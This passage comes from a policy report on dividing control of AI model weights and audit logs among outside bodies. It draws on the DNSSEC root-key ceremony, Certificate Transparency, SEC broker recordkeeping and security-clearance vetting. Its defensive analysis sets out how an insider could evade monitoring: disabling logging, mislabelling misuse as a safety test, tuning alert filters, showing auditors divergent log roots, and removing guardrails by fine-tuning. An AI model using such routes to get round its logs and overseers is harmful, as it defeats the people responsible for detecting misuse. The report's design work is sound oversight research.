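Approved operations can also do harm in combination. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a thief might extract data through a sequence of steps that the hardware permits individually. They suggest allowing only larger, prebuilt operations that somebody has checked individually and together, though this would make the system more complicated to build.

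Attestation proves which program ran but not why someone ran it, so an executive could still misuse an approved program that answers any question. The second body would have to insist that the program keep its guardrails and send a record of its use to someone outside the company.

Fine-tuning is even harder to control, because the training program has to change the weights and researchers constantly change the program. *AI Security Priorities* calls for fine-tuning to be protected as strongly as running the model. The SL5 draft, which allows only tested and signed code in the enclaves, would also ban interactive coding there. But an approved training program can still remove a model's guardrails if somebody feeds it the wrong data. The second body would therefore have to check the data or test the resulting model, which takes far more expertise than comparing hashes.

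### Limiting what leaves and recording what changes

If the SL5 draft's physical limit on outgoing bandwidth were one megabyte a second, for example, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days. The same connection could carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text a second, enough for a good deal of internal work but perhaps too little for a large public service. To save capacity, the draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and summarising results before they leave the enclave.

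The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. Compressing the weights would reduce the time needed to steal them. A patient thief could also collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate it. The limit also doesn't stop anyone from carrying a disk out. The draft confines each enclave to one building and requires encrypted physical media for transfers above the limit, so two bodies sharing custody would have to share control of the disks as well. These rules might also make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

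To guard against tampering, RAND recommends digital signatures as well as the fingerprints, or hashes, that Davidson and colleagues proposed. A developer can safely publish a hash because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. To divide control, the company could give the outside body the register of approved hashes. Each legitimate update would then need a new entry, signed by both bodies, that links the old hash to the training program, the data and the new hash. The key services could unlock only versions in the register.

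Someone could copy or misuse the weights, or change the system prompt as in the Grok episodes, and the hash would still match. Developers can also store the results of fine-tuning in a small add-on file, which changes the model's behaviour without changing the main file or its hash. The register would have to cover prompts and add-ons too.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

Outsiders have helped guard the root key of the internet's domain name system since 2010. The system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures begins with this single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the key through an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which performs the IANA functions.

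The root key signs only other keys. A different organisation, the American company Verisign, holds the separate working key that signs the records at the top of the domain name system. Most operators in the system hold both kinds of key themselves, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).

Reaching and activating the root key takes at least seven people in four roles, according to IANA's practice statement, *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (2025). A ceremony administrator and an internal witness must enter the safe room together. One safe controller opens the safe that holds the signing devices, and another opens the safe that holds the deposit boxes. Three of seven crypto officers then open their boxes, each using their own metal key and one held by the administrator, and take out the cards that activate the signing device. IANA publishes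 the PIN for every card, 11223344, in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), so the protection comes from physical possession of the cards.

The administrators, safe controllers and internal witnesses work for ICANN. The crypto officers are volunteers from the technical community. IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) announced the choice of 21 such volunteers, none of whom could be affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or the US Department of Commerce. Seven serve as crypto officers at each of two sites. The other seven hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five of them can rebuild it. All seven must prove every year that they still have their shares. A thief with five shares would still need the encrypted backups, which are in ICANN's safes.

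*Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter, Ljunggren and Lamb, 2010) describes the signing procedure. Verisign sends a file of keys to be signed. The staff compute its hash and telephone Verisign, whose representative reads out the hash of the original. If the hashes differ, the ceremony stops. Otherwise the device signs the keys, and the participants return everything to the safes. The guide calls for nine people at a routine signing, because it adds a second internal witness and a technician.

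Internal witnesses sign a statement, before a notary, that the ceremony followed the procedure. Auditors and other outsiders also watch. ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) described four ceremonies a year, each lasting about four hours. ICANN filmed them with three cameras, streamed them online, and published the scripts and system output. The volunteer community representatives paid their own expenses, and ICANN asked the public whether reimbursing them would weaken their independence.

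IANA calculates that the chance of finding enough conspirators is below one in a million, assuming that 5% of the trusted people are dishonest. The figure depends on each person's honesty being independent, although four of the seven conspirators needed work for ICANN. If ICANN ordered the misuse and its staff obeyed, they would need only three of the seven crypto officers at a site. On the same 5% assumption, the chance that at least three of those seven are dishonest is about one in 270. ICANN also chooses the crypto officers, who are volunteers. However, IANA bars auditors from helping to control the key, and nobody may hold more than one trusted role.

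### Two problems in 2020

On February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, routine maintenance revealed a faulty lock on one of the safes. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reported no danger to the contents and no interruption of service. A locksmith spent two full working days drilling, according to The Register (2020), and on February 15 Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, announced that the safe was open and the ceremony could soon begin. Schlyter and colleagues had planned for drilling if a safe combination was lost or a crypto officer was missing. The safes therefore delay ICANN's own staff but do not keep them out permanently, so security against staff also depends on the cameras and witnesses.

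The pandemic caused a harder problem a few weeks later, because the crypto officers could not travel. ICANN's options included drilling open their boxes and asking them to send in their keys. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without their holders present would destroy confidence in the arrangement. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reported that four officers sent in their keys and staff acted as their surrogates at the April ceremony. ICANN's board approved the plan. The ceremony produced enough signatures for nine months instead of three, because nobody knew when the next one could take place.

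The volunteers agreed to send their keys and could have refused until they did. But during the ceremony, employees of one organization held everything needed to use the root key. An AI developer that shared custody could appoint substitute keyholders in advance, outside the company and near each site, so that an emergency would not leave it holding all the keys.

### What would work for weights in constant use

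The division between the root key and the working key is a useful model for sharing control of the weights. Two bodies could hold a ceremony only for rare decisions, such as approving new software, exporting a copy of the weights, opening another data centre or replacing a shareholder. The automatic key services would handle daily operation within the limits set by those decisions. Witnesses would work well at the ceremonies, although a developer could hardly stream a ceremony to the public when it involves secret software.

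IANA lets signatures made with the root key remain valid for at most 21 days. An outside custodian could similarly sign a three-week permission for a data centre to run a specified model with specified software, and stop misuse by declining to renew it. The approved software would have to enforce the expiry date, or machines that had already loaded the weights could keep running the model.

A reserve of permissions would keep the service running if the custodian had a fire or a strike. In the domain name system, Verisign holds enough signatures for at least 33 days of operation if the root key is lost. With the same reserve, an AI developer could keep running for 33 days after the custodian refused to issue more permissions. To stop the service sooner, the custodian would need a separate power to cancel permissions it had already issued, and the key services would have to check for cancellations.

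Two advantages of the root key would not carry over to model weights. First, IANA allows the key to be used for only one narrow job, so an observer with the script can tell whether each use is proper. A model is used for millions of different jobs, and an improper request can look much like a legitimate one. Second, the root key can be replaced, and IANA has committed to being able to publish an interim key within 48 hours of a suspected theft.

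Losing the shares would be worse for a developer too. If too many holders lost theirs and no running machine still had the weights, the company would be unable to read its encrypted file and would have to pay to train the model again. A secret spare key would remove that risk but would also let whoever held it ignore the other body. Any spare key needs to be divided in the same way as the original, and a yearly check like IANA's would give the holders time to replace missing shares.

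### Sharing control between companies or states

Shamir considered threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who must cooperate. Rival companies or governments fit that description. Two rivals could each hold part of a model's key, with both parts needed to unlock the model, or five states could each hold a share, with any three shares enough to unlock it.

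*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a model's weights in a few physical locations, under security that another party can verify, including security against insiders. This is because a state checking how another uses AI would have to monitor every running copy, and a stolen copy would escape that monitoring. The proposal does not split the key to the weights, but remote attestation could provide some of the verification, and a shared key could let the other party refuse access to the weights as well as inspect their security.

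Shares would protect stored weights better than weights in use. A state that hosts the data centre could send in soldiers while the model is running, and the other holders of shares could then only refuse to unlock it after a restart. If the chips cannot withstand physical attack, the host might also extract the weights. The location of the machines therefore matters as much as the number of shares, and a state seeking a real veto would want inspectors in the building or part of the hardware in its own territory.

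## How can audit logs be protected from the people they record?

An administrator who wants to hide misuse of a model can delete the log entry, alter it, or stop the system from creating it. Cryptography reveals deletion and alteration with little overhead if someone outside the administrator's control keeps a small piece of evidence. Events that are never logged are much harder to deal with.

### Five powers over a log

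Control of an audit log consists of five powers: deciding which events the system records, writing entries, reading them, deleting them, and acting on what they show. On an ordinary server, the administrator has the first four, and can switch off logging for one folder, write a false entry, read what colleagues have been doing, and erase the file. A security team or a manager usually decides how to act on the entries, but they depend on the administrator for what they see.

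The powers to write, read and delete log entries can be separated. The machines that run a model have to write entries but never need to delete old ones. Investigators need to read entries but not write them, and nobody needs to delete an entry before an agreed date. An administrator normally uses a settings file to choose which events are logged. NIST counts such settings as audit information that needs protection, according to the copy of its catalogue on the website STIGViewer. A company should also log every change to the settings and send those entries to someone other than the person who made the change.

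### Making changes detectable

A hash chain gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on that entry and every entry before it. Suppose a log has four entries, coded as 12, 45, 30 and 8, and that 45 means someone copied the weights. To get each new fingerprint, a program multiplies the previous one by 3, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. The first fingerprint is 12. The second is 3 × 12 + 45 = 81. The third is 3 × 81 + 30 = 273, which becomes 73, and the last is 3 × 73 + 8 = 227, which becomes 27.

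If an administrator deletes the 45, the last fingerprint changes from 27 to 6. If the administrator replaces it with a harmless 20, the fingerprint changes to 2. This rule is so simple that the administrator could adjust another entry to get back to 27. Real systems use a hash function, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different logs with the same fingerprint.

A hash chain, in which each log entry's hash also depends on the hash before it, doesn't stop an administrator who controls the whole log. That person can change an entry, recalculate every hash from that point on and present the result as the original. Only someone who recorded the latest hash before the change, and kept it out of the administrator's reach, can prove that the log was altered, so an outside party must hold that hash. The outside party doesn't need the log itself, and a typical hash is only 32 bytes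 long.

If the company sends out a hash of the log every hour, an administrator has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries unnoticed. For rare and dangerous actions, such as exporting the weights, the company should send the hash before the action begins.

An earlier design by the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey protects entries made before an attacker captures the logging machine, so that the attacker can neither read them nor change them undetected. This works well against a hacker who breaks in and wants to erase earlier entries, but it does little against an administrator who has controlled the machine since its first day. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, instead treats the log's operator as completely untrusted. The operator must keep proving to auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible, that the log has not been tampered with.

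These proofs take a lot of work with a simple hash chain, because an auditor checking one old entry has to work through the chain. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining entries in pairs. With the same four entries and the same rule, 12 and 45 combine to give 81, while 30 and 8 give 98. Those two results combine to give 341, which the rule reduces to 41. This is the root of the tree. To prove that 45 is in the log, the operator supplies only 12 and 98. The auditor combines 12 with 45 to get 81, then combines 81 with 98 to get 41, which matches the root the auditor already holds. If 45 had been replaced with 20, the result would have been 66.

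The operator can also use the tree to prove that a longer log still contains the old one. Suppose the log grows to eight entries and the four new ones combine to give 25. The new root is 3 × 41 + 25 = 148, which becomes 48. The operator sends the auditor 25, and the auditor combines it with the stored 41 to confirm the new root without seeing any entries. With a real hash function, an operator who had altered one of the first four entries could not find a number that combines with 41 to give the new root.

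For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's program needed 3 kilobytes of data to prove that an entry was present, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. It handled 1,750 new events a second on a single processor core of the time, so processing load is not a good reason to leave a log unprotected.

A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show each auditor a different root. For example, a developer could give one root to its board and another to a regulator, and both versions would pass every test. The auditors can catch this by comparing roots, or the operator can publish each root so that everyone receives the same one.

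### Certificate Transparency

The web has used this method on a large scale for years. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file confirming its identity. Organisations called certification authorities issue these certificates, and a browser accepts one from any authority it trusts, so one careless authority can endanger every site. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. The attack motivated Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search for certificates that should not exist.

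In the procedure described by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an authority submits a certificate to a log, which returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. The website shows the browser both the certificate and the receipt. Anyone who has seen the receipt can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and failure to produce it is evidence against the log's operator. This check happens afterwards, so it doesn't delay page loading.

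Browser makers enforce the system by refusing certificates that lack receipts, often requiring receipts from at least two logs. Since June 15, 2026, Google's Chrome policy has also required authorities to log every website certificate before issuing it, according to Encryption Consulting.

The system divides the five powers fairly well. Browser makers decide what authorities must record, authorities write the entries, log operators store them, and anyone can read them. The monitoring company SSLMate keeps a 51-terabyte database with the contents of every log, according to *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again*. If monitors find a problem, browser makers can reject the certificate or the authority without the authority's consent.

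Not all log operators are independent of the certificate authorities. Let's Encrypt submits every certificate it issues to logs and also runs logs of its own, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*. The protection comes from having several operators and from outsiders who keep copies. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could show different versions of a log to different people, and they leave the remedy to other work. Until one is in place, they say, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

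An AI developer could copy most of this design, but it could not make the log public. Certificates are public documents, whereas a record of who used an unreleased model, and for what, contains many secrets. The developer would therefore have to appoint monitors rather than rely on interested outsiders.

### What the NIST controls require

NIST's base rule is that organizations must protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorized access, changes and deletion. NIST offers several optional additions to this rule. Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces the catalogue, lists these five among them:

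- write the records to hardware that physically prevents rewriting
- store them on a physically different system from the one they describe
- protect them with cryptography
- let only some of the privileged users manage logging
- require dual authorization to move or delete records

NIST also sets baselines, standard packages of controls for systems of low, moderate and high importance. The moderate baseline limits who may manage logging, and the high baseline adds separate storage and cryptographic protection. Neither includes write-once hardware or dual authorization, which would probably do the most to hinder a dishonest log administrator. If the full SL5 standard starts from the existing high baseline, it would need to add both.

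Storing logs on a separate system means that a break-in on the machine running the model does not automatically expose them, as STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components* explains. But one administrator with accounts on both machines could get around this protection. The dual authorization rule also has a gap, since it covers moving and deleting records but not turning off logging.

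The U.S. Department of Education's *Audit and Accountability Standards* (2025) notes that a federal standard makes the catalogue the mandatory baseline for government systems. But a company could adopt all five of the additions listed above and still keep every part of the log under one chief executive, because none of the five requires anyone outside the company to hold the log.

### How American brokers keep records

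Financial regulators have gone further and required access for outsiders. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs the records that stockbrokers must keep. It used to require them to store any electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" (WORM).

In practice, brokers ran their business on one system and copied records into a second, write-once (WORM) system to satisfy the rule. The SEC (2022) acknowledged that its examiners typically did not ask for the WORM copy, which was harder to search, unless they suspected that someone had altered the records. Checking for such changes is the main reason to have the copy, but brokers complained about paying for a system that they used only to comply with the rule.

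The SEC therefore now also allows a broker to keep records in its ordinary business system if the system keeps an audit trail from which the broker can recreate the original of any record that someone later changes or deletes. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) requires the trail to include every change and deletion, the date and time of each action, the identity of any individual responsible, and any other information needed to show that the record is authentic and to rebuild it.

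Trade associations had asked the SEC for a looser rule that would require only appropriate systems and controls. The SEC refused because it wanted examiners to be able to test whether a broker can produce the original record. This is a good model for AI developers because it gives an inspector much more to check than a promise to maintain appropriate controls would. For example, an inspector could pick an export of the weights from eight months ago and ask for the original request, the names of the approvers and every later change to the entry.

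The old rule also required each broker to hire an outside party that could download the records. This party promised regulators in writing to give them access if the broker did not. Critics argued that letting an outsider into the system exposed clients' data to leaks and hackers. Defenders, at least one of which sold compliance services to brokers, replied that the outsider gave regulators "an alternative and independent means to access records" and encouraged brokers to cooperate from the start.

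The SEC had proposed to replace the outside party with a senior officer of the firm, but after hearing both sides, it let each broker choose between them. An executive officer who makes the promise may appoint up to two deputies and three technical specialists, all of whom must be the firm's employees. Using an officer probably reduces the risk of leaks, but it removes the independence that the defenders valued. A regulator who suspected the chief executive would have to rely on someone who works for that executive.

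Cloud companies that stored brokers' records said they could not promise to hand over files that the brokers controlled. They are now allowed to promise instead that they will help regulators reach the records as far as they can and will not obstruct the regulators. An AI developer's cloud host could make the same promise about the developer's logs.

### Events that never reach the log

These protections don't help if an event is never logged. A hash chain proves that the entries are the ones the system wrote, but if an administrator switches off logging for ten minutes, the chain still passes every test. Crosby and Wallach also accept that a malicious user can insert garbage. For example, someone could use a model to plan a crime and record the session as a safety test.

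Brokers' staff, for example, discussed business by text message on personal phones. Their firms' recordkeeping systems did not capture those texts, so even perfect WORM storage would not have preserved them. FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules* reports that the SEC's cases over such messages led to more than $2.2 billion in penalties, according to the trade association SIFMA.

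The best protection is to make the log entry a condition of the action, as Certificate Transparency does. Websites have a strong reason to log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones. At an AI developer, the key services that unlock the weights could require a signed receipt from an outside log before releasing a key, so that no server could load the model without leaving an entry. The approved software could also require a recent receipt before answering questions.

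Requiring a log receipt works only where something enforces the requirement. Most software that looks up internet addresses does not check for receipts, so it would accept an unlogged certificate. An already decrypted copy of the weights would also run on any machine without a receipt. Strict enforcement can cause failures too. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* describes certificates that would not work on Apple devices because they relied on logs that Apple had not yet accepted. A developer would need several log holders so that a fault at one would not stop its models from running.

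An inspector can also look for missing entries by comparing the log with a record that the administrator does not control. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and its electricity use shows that nearly all of them were busy in March, but the log accounts for the work of only 9,000. Somebody would then have to explain what the rest were doing. This check could expose a secret training project, but not an executive who asked an unguarded model a few hundred questions, because that would use too little electricity to stand out from normal variation.

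### Logs that nobody reads

Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering with a log will go undetected if nobody examines it. Auditors can also check every hash and still miss misuse, because a matching hash shows only that an entry is unchanged. Someone has to read the entry and recognise that it records misuse.

*Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes how Fina, a Croatian certification authority, issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's addresses without permission. The first dated from February 2024, and all twelve went into public logs, but Cloudflare did not act until September 2025, after other people had noticed. It also mishandled the first two reports it received. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had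 misused them.

Cloudflare runs logs and sells a service that monitors them, so it was unusually well placed to notice Fina's certificates. But its system did not send alerts about certificates issued for numerical addresses. It also filtered alerts poorly, and they were so noisy that Cloudflare had not turned them on for all its domains. Cloudflare considered the discovery lucky, since Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs and most of the relevant software would still have accepted them.

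The response was quick once someone with authority knew. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, could block the certificates without Fina's permission, and began doing so about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it. Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. A log reader at an AI developer would need a similar power, such as the right to suspend an account or to make the outside custodian stop renewing permissions, or at least a way to directly contact someone who has it.

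A developer's logs will contain far more entries than people can read, so software will have to choose which ones reviewers see. Whoever sets the software's filters can hide misuse without altering the log, for example by classifying an executive's sessions as routine. The outside body should therefore control some of the filters and also read a random sample of entries that the company cannot predict.

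### Why companies would rather keep less

A complete log of a model's use would contain research plans, details of security weaknesses, employees' private questions and perhaps customers' data. Davidson and colleagues noted that it would also be useful to anyone suing the company. A company can reduce these risks by recording less, without trying to hide anything in particular.

The securities industry is pressing for narrower recordkeeping duties. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* asks the SEC to clarify which messages firms must keep and to stop requiring third parties that hold records, such as cloud companies, to promise access to them. *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), from ICI, a trade body for investment funds, calls the penalties for asset managers vastly disproportionate. The industry's case is reasonable because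 keeping every message is expensive and many are trivial. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the SEC had put two recordkeeping proposals on its agenda for October 2026, one of them to clarify or remove a vague test of which messages count as business.

Under the current rule, a broker's audit trail needs to cover only the final daily record of trades, not the changes made to it during the day. An AI developer could likewise keep full records of exports, permission changes and unguarded use, but only summaries of ordinary requests. An outside body should have to approve which activities are fully recorded, because a company that could decide this alone could leave out whatever it wanted to hide.

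Crosby and Wallach's tree also allows deletion under agreed rules. Each entry carries labels, such as how long the company must keep it, and the hashes cover the labels too. The operator can then delete expired entries and prove that it removed nothing else. A developer could use this method to delete employees' routine questions after a year without giving its administrators a general power to erase.

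### What an outside holder would need to see

An outside body that holds only hashes is a poor target for thieves, because nobody can reconstruct the log from hashes. But if the company destroys the log, the outside body can prove that the log existed but cannot learn what was in it. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to prevent a dishonest operator from destroying records in its custody, so a second copy has to be somewhere else.

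That copy can be encrypted so that the outside body stores it but cannot read it. A different body would hold the key, or the two could share it by Shamir's method. The company could no longer erase the record by destroying its own copy, and a thief who broke into the outside body would get only unreadable data. The log should never contain model weights or the keys to them, so that even a thief who decrypted it could not run the model. The models' answers also need protection, because a thief could use them to train an imitation.

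For daily monitoring, the outside body could see a short unencrypted summary of each session: the time, the model version, whether the guardrails were on, the computing power used, and a code for the user. The SEC accepts such codes in place of names in brokers' audit trails. If a third party kept the list that matches codes to names, the log holder could spot a suspicious pattern without building files on individual employees. Some secrets would still leak, since a sudden rise in computing use might reveal that a new model was in training.

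The outside body might then notice that someone had run an unguarded model for nine hours on a Sunday with no approved project. To learn who that person was and what they had asked the model, the outside body would have to persuade the other keyholders to open the log of that one session.

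## Who should decide which people are trusted with access?

Shared keys and outside logs protect a model only if the people in charge of them are willing to refuse an improper request. Whoever chooses those people can choose ones who won't refuse. Vetting has seven steps, and a developer can assign them to different parties.

Suppose a developer wants to make an engineer one of its keyholders. Somebody must already have set the criteria, such as which debts or foreign ties would rule a candidate out. An investigator looks into the engineer's past, and an adjudicator decides whether the engineer meets the criteria. If the engineer passes, the custodian hands over a key. From then on, somebody monitors the engineer for signs of trouble, somebody can take the key back, and somebody hears any appeal.

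The US government already separates some of these steps. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) requires agencies to train investigators and adjudicators for their separate duties. In *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain that a favourable decision makes someone eligible for access, but that they receive it only if they need the information for their work. An AI developer could copy this arrangement by having a vetting body certify who is eligible and requiring the custodian to appoint only from that list, so that neither could create a keyholder without the other.

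### Why custodians should not choose each other

Suppose 20 employees are qualified to hold keys, four of them would approve anything the chief executive asked for, and any three of five keyholders can unlock the weights. If someone picks the five by lot, the chance of including at least three of those four employees is about 3%. A custodian loyal to the chief executive could guarantee that outcome by appointing three of them.

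Choosing keyholders by lot doesn't help if the custodian can also remove them. It could withdraw clearance from each keyholder who refused to cooperate and have a replacement drawn, until compliant people filled three of the seats. The custodian should therefore control neither admission nor permanent removal.

The custodian does need the power to suspend someone at once, since waiting a week for a hearing would be reckless if a keyholder seemed to have taken a bribe. To prevent purges, a suspension could lapse after a few days unless the vetting body confirmed it, and the vetting body could choose who fills in for the suspended person. A custodian might still suspend three people on a Friday night, so several suspensions at once should also freeze exports of the weights until an outsider has looked into the suspensions.

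Other separations matter less. Investigators who also decide cases will tend to defend their own findings, but a good appeal can correct that. Monitoring has to stay fairly close to the company, because colleagues and supervisors are usually the first to notice when someone behaves differently. The risk of this closeness is tolerable if the people who monitor can report a concern but can't decide what happens next.

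### Private vetting in the SL5 draft

A developer could run the vetting scheme in the SL5 draft by itself. Thiergart and colleagues propose that the company assign each job one of five levels, based on the access it involves, and review the levels each year. The scheme includes a private version of the SF-86 and interviews for the top two levels. The government's SF-86 asks about past addresses, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal convictions, but a company using its own version can draw only on sources a private firm may lawfully use.

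People at higher levels accept more obligations:

| Level | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Keep the company's secrets and accept monitoring |
| 3 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also give notice of travel and acknowledge the dual authorization rules |
| 5 | Also follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

Only people at level 5 may enter the hardened rooms without an escort. Even people at level 4 need a level 5 escort. The company rescreens people at the top level only slightly more often (every 13 months) than those at the bottom (every 18), so the extra protection at the top comes mainly from the interviews, the closer monitoring and the obligations. New staff can get provisional access before their vetting is complete if the company adds other controls.

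Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest a private company can get to a government clearance, but they call private vetting "inherently limited" and think developers may need government help. They also leave open how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard and whether the monitoring is feasible under strict state laws in California and Illinois. California's laws are a pressing concern because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Private vetting is also weaker because lying on the government's form is a federal crime, whereas someone who lies on a company's version mainly risks losing the job.

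The draft leaves the criteria for decisions to a companion document. Its screening rules do not require the company to give reasons or to allow an appeal, and they let one security chief run every step. These gaps may not matter much for catching spies, but they leave a keyholder who refuses the chief executive with very little protection.

### What a government could add

A government can check a candidate against intelligence that no company may see, and its investigators don't work for the company's chief executive. Nevo proposes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates applicants for security clearances, develop screening for AI staff with sensitive access. He wants the process to be quick enough for hiring and says it may require exceptions to employment law, citing nuclear regulation as a precedent.

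At American nuclear power stations, the operator decides which workers may enter sensitive areas unescorted, but it follows public rules and receives FBI criminal records through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It must tell rejected workers why they were rejected and offer them an impartial review, but they stay out during the review. This system would suit AI developers fairly well, because the state supplies information and minimum standards without picking the staff. The main drawback is that the reviewer can be another manager at the same company.

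Full government clearances would cause more trouble. They can take many months, and the US grants them almost exclusively to its own citizens, while AI developers recruit from all over the world. A government that could remove any keyholder could also get rid of those who would block its own misuse of AI, just as a chief executive could. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people who could use AI to seize power.

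### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme. In December 1953 the commission suspended his clearance, citing his past ties to communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. It gave him written charges and a hearing that lasted about four weeks in the spring of 1954, where he had lawyers and called witnesses. A three-member board found him loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

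Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman and a personal enemy of Oppenheimer, took part in most of these steps. He helped choose the board and the lawyer who argued the case against Oppenheimer, received FBI reports on Oppenheimer's conversations with his own lawyers, and then voted on the outcome. Before the hearing, the board spent a week reading the secret file with the lawyer arguing against Oppenheimer, while Oppenheimer's lead lawyer had no clearance to see it. The commission's general manager then sent the commissioners a recommendation that partly changed the charges, and Oppenheimer's side had no chance to answer it.

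Jennifer Granholm, the US energy secretary, vacated the decision in December 2022 on the grounds that the commission had broken its own rules. She did not reconsider whether Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967, should have had a clearance.

The commission divided investigation, hearing and final decision among different people, but this did little good because one man could influence all of them. A developer could have the same problem if it published its criteria, hired investigators and set up an appeal panel, but let its chief executive choose everyone involved.

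### Egan and the limits of court review

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could not decide whether the Navy was right to refuse a man a security clearance. He had lost his job at a naval facility because the Navy refused him the clearance over his criminal record, and he had been able to reply to the refusal before he appealed to the board. A clearance rests on a prediction of what someone might do under pressure, and in the court's view an "outside nonexpert body" cannot reasonably review that prediction. The board could still check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures.

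Lower courts have applied this reasoning to themselves. In *Lee v. Garland* (Katsas, 2024), an FBI employee lost his clearance after failing three polygraph tests and then lost his job. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to review even his constitutional objections to the FBI's judgment. Goldberg writes in *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* that this court has never entertained a challenge to the merits of an individual clearance decision.

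The same court does review agencies' methods. It has considered whether questions put to staff violated their privacy, and has allowed a claim that a colleague triggered an investigation by knowingly giving false information.

*Egan* rests on a sound argument. No tribunal can predict whether an engineer will steal model weights two years from now, and one that restored access whenever the evidence was weak would eventually restore it to a spy. A tribunal can still check whether the company applied its published criteria and relied on accurate facts.

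The *Egan* rule may not cover AI developers, because it rests on the president's authority over classified information, and model weights are private property. If the government vetted AI staff, it would probably still ask courts for the same deference. In *Lee*, the court left room for a different result if Congress restricted the executive's discretion. A law creating government vetting for AI developers could therefore set the standards judges would use to review vetting decisions.

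### The clearance revocations of 2025

In March 2025 President Trump ordered every agency to revoke the clearances of a list of people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). The list also named Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had held a clearance for more than two decades and had represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's impeachment over Ukraine. The order's stated reason was that access was "no longer in the national interest" for anyone on the list.

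The government acknowledged in court that the agencies had carried out the order revoking Zaid's security clearance without assessing him individually. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that he could not review a security judgment about Zaid, but found that nobody had made one. He could review Zaid's claim that he had been denied the usual process. Ali found that the revocation was probably retaliation for Zaid's legal work and blocked the order as it applied to Zaid. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, he also found that the revocation had probably violated due process, because it shut Zaid out of his profession and damaged his reputation without a hearing. Other judges in the same court had already ruled for four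 law firms whose staff had lost clearances.

The government appealed. At the hearing on the law firms' cases in May 2026, its lawyer said that courts could not review a decision to revoke a security clearance, even one based on race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* reported that the judges asked why the government relied on the "national interest" in some places and on national security in others. Paul Clement, for the firms, cited a lawyer who received a clearance in February 2025 after an exhaustive individual review. Weeks later, the government suspended the clearances of everyone at the firm, including that lawyer's. The Texas Lawbook quoted Clement as doubting that the president had weighed, for each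 person, all 13 factors that normally govern such decisions.

Zaid waited nine months for his ruling, and he won because the government had skipped its normal procedures entirely. The injunction still let agencies use those procedures to revoke his clearance for other reasons. An official who held a hearing and wrote plausible reasons would be much harder to challenge, because courts would then be reviewing the kind of judgment that *Egan* protects. It therefore matters more that the people who decide are independent than that someone can sue them afterwards.

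### How Britain approves senior bankers

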